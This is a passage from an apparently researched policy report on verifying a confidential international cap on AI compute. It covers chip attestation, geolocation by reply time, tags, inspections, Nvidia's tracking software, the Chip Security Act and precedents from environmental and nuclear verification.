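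The participants therefore have to agree on which questions the system will answer and how it will compute the answers. The Estonian software enforced the approved study plan, so an analyst couldn't keep asking new questions until one exposed a particular person. It could also have added noise to the results, but the researchers left that out because they wanted accurate figures.

False inputs are the more serious problem for a compute cap. The Danish researchers saw little need to protect against cheating because the farmers wanted the auction to work. An operator in a state over its cap may have a strong reason to understate its holding, and its government may help it do so.

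Secrecy also makes honest mistakes harder to repair. Lapets and colleagues found that one wrong entry affects the whole result and that correcting it is often impossible. In a later project on companies' spending with minority-owned businesses, one participant entered a figure above the system's limit of about 4.29 billion. The team recovered because the system reported an error. It would not report one if D entered 100,000 instead of 320,000, because both figures are within the limit.

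A program could flag suspicious entries, such as a figure from D that had halved since the last quarter, but D could understate its holding from the start. Inspectors would still have to open D's commitment and count the chips, so somebody outside D must eventually see its figure. As with a cap proof, the calculation would not show that operator F was missing.

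## Tying declared entries to physical chips

Suppose operator D's 100,000 H100-equivalents are 40,000 GB300s, and Nvidia has told the verifier that it delivered all 40,000. D secretly sells 4,000 of them to a buyer in a neighboring state that has reached its own cap. D still has to list 40,000 chips to match the deliveries. It can invent 4,000 serial numbers, keep the sold chips on the list, or enter 4,000 of the remaining chips twice. D could commit to any of these false lists and still produce a valid cap proof.

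A simpler way for a state to get under its own cap is to leave chips off its list. If D has 128,000 GB300s (320,000 H100-equivalents), it can list 40,000 with real serial numbers and omit the other 88,000. Most of the methods below test listed chips, so they are much better at detecting D's secret sale than at detecting chips that D never listed.

### A key inside each chip

A chip can prove its identity with a pair of keys. It signs messages with a private key that never leaves the chip, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. A check would work as follows:

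1. During manufacture, the chip generates its private key, or the maker puts one in. The maker signs a certificate saying that the public key belongs to a genuine GB300.
2. D lists the public keys of its 40,000 chips, and its government seals the list.
3. The verifier sends each listed chip a challenge, a random number that nobody could have predicted.
4. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
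5. The verifier checks the signature with the public key, and the certificate with the maker's own key.

The signature can use Schnorr's method from the cap proofs, replacing the verifier's question with a hash whose input includes the random number. At about 100 bytes each, 40,000 signatures would total about 4 megabytes.

This check catches invented serial numbers, because no chip holds the private keys needed to produce their responses. It also catches duplicates, because the same public key would appear twice. The random number must be new each time. Otherwise, D could record its chips' responses, sell the chips, and replay the responses next quarter.

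But a signed reply shows only that the chip is running somewhere. If the buyer cooperated, the 4,000 chips that D sold could send signed replies over the internet from the neighboring state.

### The maker's production list

The verifier could also ask the maker for every public key it has certified and look for keys that no state has declared. If undeclared operator F's 220,000 H100-equivalents were 88,000 GB300s, their keys would appear on Nvidia's list but not in any declaration. The same comparison would reveal the 88,000 chips that D left out.

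The list alone wouldn't show where those chips were. They might be in F's warehouse, in a country outside the agreement, in a crate or in a scrapyard. Including the country of delivery would narrow the search. Naming the buyers would narrow it further, but would also reveal the maker's customers to the verifier.

Even the chipmaker may not know who has its chips. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that some customers buy directly from Nvidia, while others buy through server builders, distributors or many small resellers. They propose that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keep a central registry of chip owners, though covering resales abroad would require help from foreign governments and firms.

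Shipping records may not show where a chip ends up. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* describes a recent case in which Bloomberg found Nvidia Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data center, and the server builder Gigabyte confirmed that it had originally shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia. Malaysia's trade minister has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its GPUs. A government that can't get customer data from its operators may ask the chipmaker instead, bypassing any confidentiality it had promised the operators.

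Matching the maker's list with the operators' lists in secret, on the Estonian model, would expose only the number of undeclared chips.

### Estimating a chip's location from its reply time

The time a chip takes to answer limits how far away it can be. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so with times in milliseconds:

greatest distance = 200 km × (reply time − signing time) ÷ 2

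If a chip takes 5 milliseconds to reply to a server's challenge and needs 1 of them to sign, it is at most 400 kilometers from the server, assuming the signal travels through optical fiber. A radio signal through the air would travel faster, so a strict verifier would allow 600 kilometers. Repeating the test from several servers at known places, called landmarks, gives a circle on the map around each one, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

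Internet traffic often takes detours and waits in queues, which makes the circles too large. Some systems therefore estimate distance from typical delays instead of the physical limit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that this estimate is tighter but easier to manipulate. Slowing a reply only makes the chip look farther away, and a verifier can treat any chip it can't place in the right country as missing. An unusually fast private line is a bigger problem because it can make a distant chip look close. Using many landmarks and repeating the measurements makes this harder to do consistently.

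Researchers have built a rudimentary version of the method for the H100. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. The method works only after an operator has installed a chip and connected it to a network, so it can't track a chip in transit. Chips in a data center kept off the internet for security can't respond to the landmarks, which O'Gara and colleagues list as an open problem.

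The method is also imprecise. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country, so the method would probably catch D's sale to the neighboring state. It wouldn't show whether a chip was in Abilene or at the next Stargate site, 20 kilometers (12 miles) away. It might not even distinguish Singapore from Johor, the Malaysian data center region across the strait.

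Whoever runs the landmarks learns roughly where each operator's chips are. This would matter mostly to small operators such as E, whose sites are hard to find from outside. A custodian could run the landmarks and report only whether every listed chip responded from inside the declaring state.

### Stickers, tags and returned chips

Printed serial numbers are easy to fake. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly conspired to smuggle servers to China and set up non-working replicas with copied labels and serial-number stickers to show inspectors. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection.

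Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first, then confirming the result by having a running chip sign a challenge, which the replicas could not have done. An inspector at D's rack could disconnect it from outside networks before the challenge, so that no chip elsewhere could answer in its place.

A physical tag lets inspectors recognize a machine on their next visit. One type is a drop of clear resin full of reflective flakes. The inspector photographs the flakes' random pattern, which is very hard to copy, and peeling off the tag disturbs it. Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, developed tags like this for arms control around the end of the Cold War. On a server, the tag would have to seal the case as well as mark it, or D could remove the chips and leave the tagged case behind.

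Tags help inspectors detect swapped machines, and racks that D moves from one nearby site to another ahead of them. They also complicate repairs. A study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs, cited by Avellar and Grunewald, found that the data center replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, D would have to break about 180 seals a year and account for each one. Tagging every chip would also show inspectors how many D has, so it would be better to tag only the entries opened by a random draw.

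Inspectors could also have owners send them chips, which would let them check a declaration without seeing the site. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, BIS picks serial numbers at random, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a place such as a nearby American embassy. If D had sold a tenth of its listed chips, requesting 29 would give about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one that was sold. But new servers often have several chips on one board, so D might have to send the whole board. A Chinese operator would also be very unlikely to reinstall a chip that had spent two days in an American embassy, so either a neutral custodian would have to receive the chips or owners would have to accept losing a few.

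| Check | What it catches | What it may expose |
|---|---|---|
| Signed reply to a new challenge | Invented serial numbers and duplicates | Which chips each operator has |
| Maker's production list | Certified chips that nobody declared | The maker's sales and customers |
| Reply times | Chips in another country or at a distant site | Approximate site of each chip |
| Tags and inspection | Replicas, swaps and moves between nearby sites | Chip count and layout of the opened sites |
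| Random returns | Chips that the owner can't produce in time | The identity of the requested chips |

None of these checks can detect a chip that never responds and isn't on any list. If F's chips came from a factory that kept them out of its records, the verifier would again depend on satellite images, electricity data and people willing to talk.

### Proving a chip is genuine without saying which one

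Ordinary signatures let a verifier follow each chip from quarter to quarter. If 5,000 keys disappeared from C's list and appeared on E's, the verifier would know that E had acquired C's old chips. Group signatures, which David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced in 1991, prevent this tracking. The maker sets up a group, such as all GB300s, with a single public key. Each chip has its own secret and a credential from the maker, and it uses them to sign the verifier's challenge. The group's public key lets anyone check that a genuine GB300 produced the signature, but not identify which one.

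In the original design, a group manager can still identify the signer. If the maker were the manager, it could work out its customers' holdings whenever it saw the signatures. A later variant called direct anonymous attestation removes the manager's ability to identify signers, and the computer industry adopted it for security chips in PCs.

Anonymity creates a new problem, because one chip could answer 40,000 times and pass for all of D's. The remedy is a pseudonym that stays the same for one quarter. The verifier publishes a number b for the quarter, and a chip with the secret s has to include

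pseudonym = bˢ

in its reply, along with a zero-knowledge proof that s is the secret in its credential. The arithmetic uses remainders, as in the Pedersen commitments. With remainders after division by 23, b = 2 and s = 5, the chip's pseudonym is 9, because 2⁵ is 32. However often it answers that quarter, it has to give 9, so the verifier would notice the repetition. Next quarter b changes to 3 and the pseudonym becomes 13. In a real system, with much larger numbers, nobody without the secret could tell that the two pseudonyms came from the same chip.

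Using the same b for every country would also reveal when two states had declared the same chip, for example because an American firm owned it and a Malaysian data center housed it. The maker could publish the number of credentials it had issued instead of a list of keys. Subtracting the number of pseudonyms worldwide from that total would give the number of chips that hadn't responded.

The pseudonyms still have to be counted, and their number is a trade secret. If D sent its 40,000 replies directly to the verifier, the verifier would learn D's holding. D's government could mix the replies of all five operators first, but the verifier would then learn the national total for GB300s and could subtract last quarter's total to find the change. A state could in principle prove that the hidden count in its declaration matched the number of valid, different pseudonyms without revealing the pseudonyms.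 That proof would have to cover tens of thousands of signatures for D alone, which is far more work than proving that five numbers stay under a cap.

### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia's chips have had the necessary security functions since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Intel offers a service with Nvidia that checks an H100 together with the Intel Xeon processor beside it. The companies built the service for confidential computing, but a verifier could use the kind of signed reply it returns to confirm that a declared chip exists.

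Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the closest thing to an inventory check. Nvidia presented it in December 2025 as optional software for monitoring the health of a data center's GPUs. The operator installs a small program on each server. According to Nvidia, the program collects measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, which the GPU signs with its own key. An Nvidia service compares these measurements with expected values and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on demand.

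Fleet Intelligence can monitor Hopper chips but runs this integrity check only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It also estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI hardware) outside the United States to use software that lets them confirm the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia gave no start date. It said the software already covered more than 100,000 data center GPUs, about as many as Epoch AI estimates are in two of the eight buildings in Abilene.

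Some customers may accept the monitoring in exchange for chips. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, which sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, said his company would adopt the software if that helped get its orders approved (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

Fleet Intelligence sends the chipmaker far too much data to be a good model for a compute declaration. The program streams power use, temperatures, errors and how busy the chips are to Nvidia's cloud, while a verifier would need only proof that each chip was genuine and in the right country. A supplier that could see operator C's chips running at full capacity might be less willing to offer C a discount on the next order. Nvidia has published the program's source code, so operators can check what it sends.

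Leaving the maker out entirely is hard. Intel offers a version of its service that checks Nvidia GPUs on the customer's own computers, but it still requests the expected values and certificate status from Nvidia. If those requests identified individual chips, Nvidia could learn which ones a verifier was checking. The verifier could avoid this by downloading one list of canceled certificates for all chips.

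### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would make some form of tracking compulsory for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. The approved version did not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). It gave the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism", which could be software, hardware or on-site audits.

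Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the Act calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or unannounced. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, because an owner who knew the audit date could borrow chips for the day or set up replicas.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request for comment. Nvidia's announcement of November 30 makes "infeasible"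 hard to defend, but "untested" is fairer because nobody has shown that the location check would withstand a government determined to defeat it.

By early December the chip bill had cleared its last major obstacle before a vote. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. If passed, the chip bill would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Chips that stay in the United States would be exempt, so the bill would give China no information about American holdings.

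### When the verifier distrusts the maker

A verifier can trust a signed reply only as far as it trusts the company that certified the key. If the US government ordered Nvidia to certify keys for chips that didn't exist, or to leave some chips off its production list, a Chinese verifier would have trouble noticing. An American verifier would have the same worry about Huawei. It is also unclear whether Huawei's AI chips have keys that outsiders could check. Google designs chips for its own data centers, so it would be vouching for its own inventory.

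Watching the factories would help with both kinds of fraud. Inspectors at a packaging plant could count finished chips, compare the number with the certificates, and open a few chips chosen at random. China would have to admit foreigners to the plants that make Huawei's chips, which it might resist more strongly than visits to data centers. The alternative is tags that both governments apply and inspect, since these don't depend on the maker.

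China already objects to tracking functions in American chips. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and pointed to American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. Nvidia has denied that its chips contain backdoors, kill switches or spyware, according to Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location*.

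Even if Nvidia's denial is true of its current chips, it may not resolve a Chinese operator's concerns. O'Gara and colleagues discuss chips that would stop working in a prohibited country or when a digital license expired. An identity key can't switch off a chip, but a licensing system would need similar keys and secure storage, so an operator could reasonably ask what the next firmware update would add. An agreement could limit the identity key to signing challenges and let both sides inspect the firmware, though checking that the hardware does nothing beyond what was agreed would be much harder.

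### Why keys need inspectors

Researchers have broken some attestation systems after gaining physical access to the hardware. An operator has that access for as long as it owns the chip, and a government that wanted to cheat could give the operator use of a laboratory. If D had copies of the keys from the 4,000 chips it sold, other machines in its data center could respond to attestation requests in their place, and both the signatures and the reply times would look right.

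How much this matters depends on who is cheating. O'Gara and colleagues use a scale that runs from attackers who spend little and fear discovery to those who spend heavily and don't care who finds out. A neocloud that depends on Nvidia for its next delivery is near the bottom. A state hiding chips from a rival would spend a lot but still want to avoid being caught, so the possibility of a surprise visit should matter to it.

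The H100 appears to have a defense against owners who reinstall old firmware, but Scher and Thiergart think it is probably too weak for this purpose and that verification could require new chips.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend running the cheap remote checks continuously and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. For a compute cap, some visits would also have to be random, because a state with copied keys could make sure that nothing looked wrong. Inspectors would go to the chips listed in the entries the draw had opened, disconnect the racks, challenge the chips and check their tags.

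Chips without usable keys would depend on tags and visits from the start. Fleet Intelligence doesn't support the A100, which is one generation older than Hopper. The roughly 1,448 A100s at xAI's Atlanta site amount to fewer than 500 H100-equivalents. A verifier might ignore a holding of that size, but not hundreds of thousands of old chips across a country. The verifier could count every old chip the maker had sold in that country as still running unless its owner could show that it had been scrapped or exported.

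The stock of hard-to-verify chips also grows while governments negotiate. O'Gara and colleagues therefore favor methods that could work on chips already in use, such as software updates, over new designs that would take years to reach production.

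## Whether confidentiality makes cheating easier

One argument against confidential declarations is that they make cheating less risky. False reports often come to light because someone outside the official system, such as a journalist, a rival firm, a local official or a researcher, compares what a firm or government declared with what they can find out for themselves. If the declaration is secret, most of these outsiders cannot make that comparison.

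### What outsiders have caught

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, has banned production of the gas CFC-11 worldwide since 2010. Countries report their own production, and the treaty has no inspectors to check it. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* describes how scientists found that global emissions had risen since 2013, mainly because of eastern China. That region emitted about 6,400 metric tons a year from 2008 to 2012 and 13,400 from 2014 to 2017, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already found widespread illegal use of the gas in China's foam industry, according to its *New atmospheric study pinpoints large scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. Chinese authorities later said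 they had destroyed several illegal plants.

A German factory is a harder test of the argument because its figures were public. Solvay's plant in Bad Wimpfen reported releasing 56 kilograms of SF₆, an extremely potent greenhouse gas, to the national emissions register for 2023. Scientists estimated that it had released about 30 metric tons, more than 500 times as much. Industry Decarbonization's *Super-Emitter of the most Damaging Greenhouse Gas found in Germany* points out that the plant had reported exactly 60 kilograms for most years between 2014 and 2022. Anyone could have noticed the repeated figure, but it was odd readings at an air-monitoring station in 2020 that led to the discovery.

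The scientists told local authorities in 2023, and by September 2025, after an official order, the plant had cut its emissions by 86 percent. The press named it only in December, more than two years after the scientists' tip, so telling officials privately was enough to get most of the reduction. A check of national figures would have missed the factory. According to the German Environment Agency's *F-gases*, Germany's total broadly matched what it had reported to the United Nations, while the estimates for some individual sources had apparently been too high.

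Nuclear inspectors have missed things too. In August 2002, an Iranian exile group announced that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. People still dispute whether the group discovered the plant on its own or learned of it from an intelligence agency. Iran argued that it had not yet been obliged to declare the plant because there was no nuclear material in it.

North Korea's declaration to the IAEA was confidential, but inspectors still discovered for themselves that it was false. In 1992, the government told the agency that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. The agency analyzed samples from the site and concluded that North Korea had done so several times.

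Outsiders clearly find violations that officials miss, but the cases are weaker evidence that there are many such outsiders. Each discovery came from a small group with an unusual instrument or source, and none came from a commercial rival. Local officials in Germany had Solvay's implausible figures for years. The record may also make outsiders look more effective than they are, because they publish what they find and inspectors often can't.

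Having more observers makes cheating easier to detect only if they check in different ways. Suppose ten people each have an independent 10 percent chance of noticing a false entry. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent, and it falls to 27 percent if secrecy leaves only three of them. But if all ten rely on the same satellite images, and the building has no visible fans, they are hardly better than one observer.

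### What they needed to know

The scientists who found the CFC-11 emissions did not need any firm's declaration, because the permitted amount of new production was zero. Under a compute cap, someone who photographs a data center with 44,000 H100-equivalents has found a violation only if the state left it out of its declaration or the national total is over the cap. Similarly, Wasil and colleagues mention a private group, the Open Nuclear Network, that used commercial satellite images to show tunneling and drilling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site, but a violation is much harder to show without a declaration to compare the images with. Keeping declarations secret would therefore hinder outsiders trying to detect cheating more in a compute agreement than it would have under the CFC ban.

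People could still investigate sites if declarations were confidential. If operator D really had 128,000 GB300s at one site instead of the 40,000 it declared, they would need about 312 megawatts of IT power instead of 98. A researcher could publish an estimate of 312 megawatts without knowing that it contradicted D's declaration, but a custodian with D's entry would see the contradiction at once. The researcher's work would therefore still be useful, provided that the custodian had a duty to read it.

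Smaller sites are also harder for outsiders to detect. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a satellite-image classifier that recognized every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but missed all four below that size. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, a site's cooling equipment looks like a hotel's or a supermarket's, and 100 H100-equivalents would fit in a 12-meter container. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone can rule out secret sites of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state is actively hiding them.

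Sales records show who owns chips better than they show where the chips are. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, far more than it had matched to particular sites. Anyone could compare operators' counts with such sales estimates if the counts were public, but only the government and the custodian could do so if they were confidential.

Publishing the addresses of existing sites above 10 megawatts would restore much of the outside scrutiny that secrecy removes. Neighbors, electricians and local reporters could notice that a building was missing from the list without learning how many chips any operator had. This would barely harm operator A, since its buildings are already well known, but it might expose an operator E site that nobody had noticed.

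### Three ways to replace the missing observers

The custodian can still challenge a sealed declaration one site at a time, as in the escrow for North Korea. A journalist who found one of undeclared operator F's buildings could prompt such a challenge. If the declaration included the building, the custodian could open its chip count and compare it with the journalist's evidence.

Intelligence agencies can compare their own findings with opened entries. In February 1993, the United States showed the IAEA's board satellite images of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. The images and the IAEA's own samples supported its demand for a special inspection. North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so detecting the false declaration did not by itself restore compliance.

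Governments don't always share what they know. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, describe how the United States learned in 1978 that Pakistan had misled it about its nuclear weapons program but kept the evidence to itself. Sharing intelligence can expose an informant or show the target which communications to stop using. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes intelligence sharing under nuclear treaties as "voluntary, informal, and inconsistent". Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing is risky for both intelligence agencies and inspectors but considers it critical to effective verification.

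Random openings reduce this difficulty. If the custodian opened D's entry because it was drawn at random, American analysts could share their estimate with the custodian without revealing which site had made them suspicious, though they would still have to trust the custodian with the estimate. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives a central body this role, but the United States and China are expected to continue verifying independently.

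Insiders may be the best source of information on small sites, because they can know about a site without seeing its cooling equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends secure channels, including anonymous ones, for reporting secret AI projects. Baker and colleagues prefer narrow, non-public whistleblower programs, which would let an employee report to a custodian without publishing the employer's secrets. They consider these programs relatively ready to use but can't say how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are.

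Paying whistleblowers might encourage them to report cheating. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues cite a case in which three people shared $83 million after exposing Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' funds. A compute custodian would need another way to fund rewards unless the agreement included fines.

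Secrecy can also make insiders less likely to report a false declaration. A technician at D may know that the building holds 128,000 chips but not that the government declared 40,000, and so have no reason to report anything. The custodian could solve this by regularly interviewing staff and asking ordinary questions, such as how many racks are in each hall. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews too, in their case because a state might block employees from contacting the verifier. Interviewing everyone also makes talking to the custodian less suspicious.

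### The case for keeping secrets

Confidentiality may also make cheating harder, because without it a state might refuse to make a declaration, leaving the verifier with none to check. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who blame the transparency-security tradeoff for many failures of arms control. No law can force the United States or China to join an agreement, so either could stay out if joining required a public inventory.

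The most direct statistical evidence comes from nuclear inspections. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, found that after the IAEA improved its protection of secrets, states shared more intelligence with it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. This is encouraging for a custodian that wants tips, but those states volunteered information about other countries, whereas a compute declaration requires a government to report on itself.

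It also doesn't cover firms with a legal duty to report. The low response to the EU's data center rules shows that a promise of secrecy isn't enough to make firms report, and Solvay's figures show that a firm can file a false return in a public register. Neither case shows what those firms would have reported under the opposite rule. Publicity might have made Solvay more careful, or it might have given the company a reason to report a low figure. The claim that confidentiality produces more honest returns is plausible but unproven for compulsory reporting.

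Publicity can also do harm after a violation. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that exposing violations can weaken a treaty by showing how common they are and by making each one look more threatening to other states. If China learned from a newspaper that the United States had exceeded its cap, it might start adding chips before anyone had checked the story. A short private investigation could prevent that, but an indefinite one would protect the violator.

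### Trade secrets claimed in bad faith

Suppose a random draw picks one of D's sites, and D's government says that inspectors can't enter because a client's equipment is secret. The other state can't tell whether the claim is true or a way to hide 88,000 chips.

In a trade dispute over shipbuilding, the European Union accused South Korea of subsidizing its shipyards. South Korea refused to provide details of their costs, saying disclosure would put the shipyards at a disadvantage. Carnegie and Carson note that neither the EU nor anyone else could tell whether the figures were commercially sensitive or incriminating. They argue that a neutral international body should receive such information in confidence, check it and publish only its conclusions.

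The declaring state shouldn't rule on its own confidentiality claim, and the other state has an interest in rejecting it. The custodian is a better choice, but its inspectors want access and may give too little weight to the secret. A small standing panel could decide instead, with one member chosen by each state and a neutral chair. Its members would examine the disputed equipment on site, take no copies, and decide whether the information was secret and whether inspectors could get what they needed without it, as under managed access.

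The parties could agree in advance that trade secrecy never justifies withholding a chip count from inspectors, so the panel would have to meet less often. When it did meet, inspectors could seal the exits so that nobody could use the delay to remove racks.

The panel could respond without proving bad faith, by counting a closed site as holding as many chips as its power supply would allow until inspectors got in. A 100-megawatt site with a declared 20,000 GB300s, or 50,000 H100-equivalents, would then count as about 86,000 H100-equivalents. The extra 36,000 would come out of the state's margin of 200,000, so six such sites would put the state over its cap. Baker and colleagues mention a harsher rule, based on nuclear practice, that would treat a refusal to cooperate as evidence of a violation. In 1999, in a dispute over Canadian aircraft subsidies, World Trade Organization judges similarly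 ruled that a panel may draw an unfavorable conclusion from a refusal to provide information.

Accusers can also use secrecy to avoid scrutiny. Patton and Podvig note that disputes are hard to settle when a state alleges a violation but won't show its evidence. The same panel could examine the intelligence privately. If the accuser refused even that, the custodian could still include the site in its next draw, but it shouldn't find a violation on the accusation alone.

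### One scheme for the five operators

The methods work better together. Operators A to E would file their returns with their government, which would seal every entry and publish the commitments. The government would also publish the addresses of existing sites above 10 megawatts and a zero-knowledge proof that the total was within the cap of 1,200,000, but not the total itself.

The custodian would receive the location, operator and power of every site. Each quarter, the chip model and count would be revealed for a randomly chosen fifth of the sites, and inspectors would visit those sites and collect signed replies from the chips. Secure multiparty computation would compare chipmakers' sales with the operators' lists and give the custodian only the number of chips missing. Customers' names would stay sealed unless a dispute depended on them, and expansion plans would stay sealed until the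 new chips were running.

| Reader | At the start | In routine checks | After a challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Addresses of large sites; proof that the total is within the cap | A new proof each quarter; number of inspections and false entries | Whether there was a violation, and how long the case took |
| Rival operators | The same, plus their own entries | The same, plus results for their own sites | The same as the public |
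| Declaring state | Every entry | Inspectors' findings on its territory | The allegation, and evidence that would not expose a source |
| Custodian | Location, operator and power of every site | Chip model and count at drawn sites; number of missing chips | The site's full entry, including users if necessary |
| Other state | The same as the public, plus a warning if the total passes 1,100,000 | Whether each opened entry matched the inspection | The finding, and the disputed count if there was a violation |

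If D declared 98 megawatts for a site that outsiders estimated at 312, the custodian would open the count and send inspectors. If D's government declared the power truthfully and falsified only the count, the power estimate would not reveal the false entry. A single false entry would then have a 20 percent chance of being drawn each quarter and a 59 percent chance of being drawn at least once in a year. It would be obvious if one large building belonging to F were missing from the public list, but it might not be if 220 small ones were missing, and the custodian would have to rely on sales records and insiders.

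Anyone can check the proof and the addresses, but the public has to take the custodian's word that inspectors really counted the chips, and this is the weakest part of the public check. Publishing how long each case took would at least show if the custodian had said nothing about one for two years.

The danger with rival operators is that they learn too much, most likely from people. For example, an inspector who had counted D's chips could later take a job at C. The published information would reveal much less, although a competitor could combine E's address with a satellite estimate of its power.

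The declaring state sees every entry but relies on its operators to report honestly. D could hide chips from its own government, which would then seal a false declaration in good faith. To avoid this, the government would have to audit its operators before the custodian did.

The custodian is weakest at finding small undeclared sites. The sales comparison helps only with chips whose makers report them, and interviews help only if someone talks. The custodian is also an attractive target for spies. Carnegie and Carson found that the international bodies they studied rarely leaked sensitive information, but one official told them that members expected a few states to get into some of his organization's systems.

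The other state mostly receives the custodian's conclusions without the evidence behind them, so its greatest vulnerability is a custodian that is incompetent or biased. It could test for both by reporting a site that its own intelligence agencies already know well and comparing the custodian's answer with theirs.
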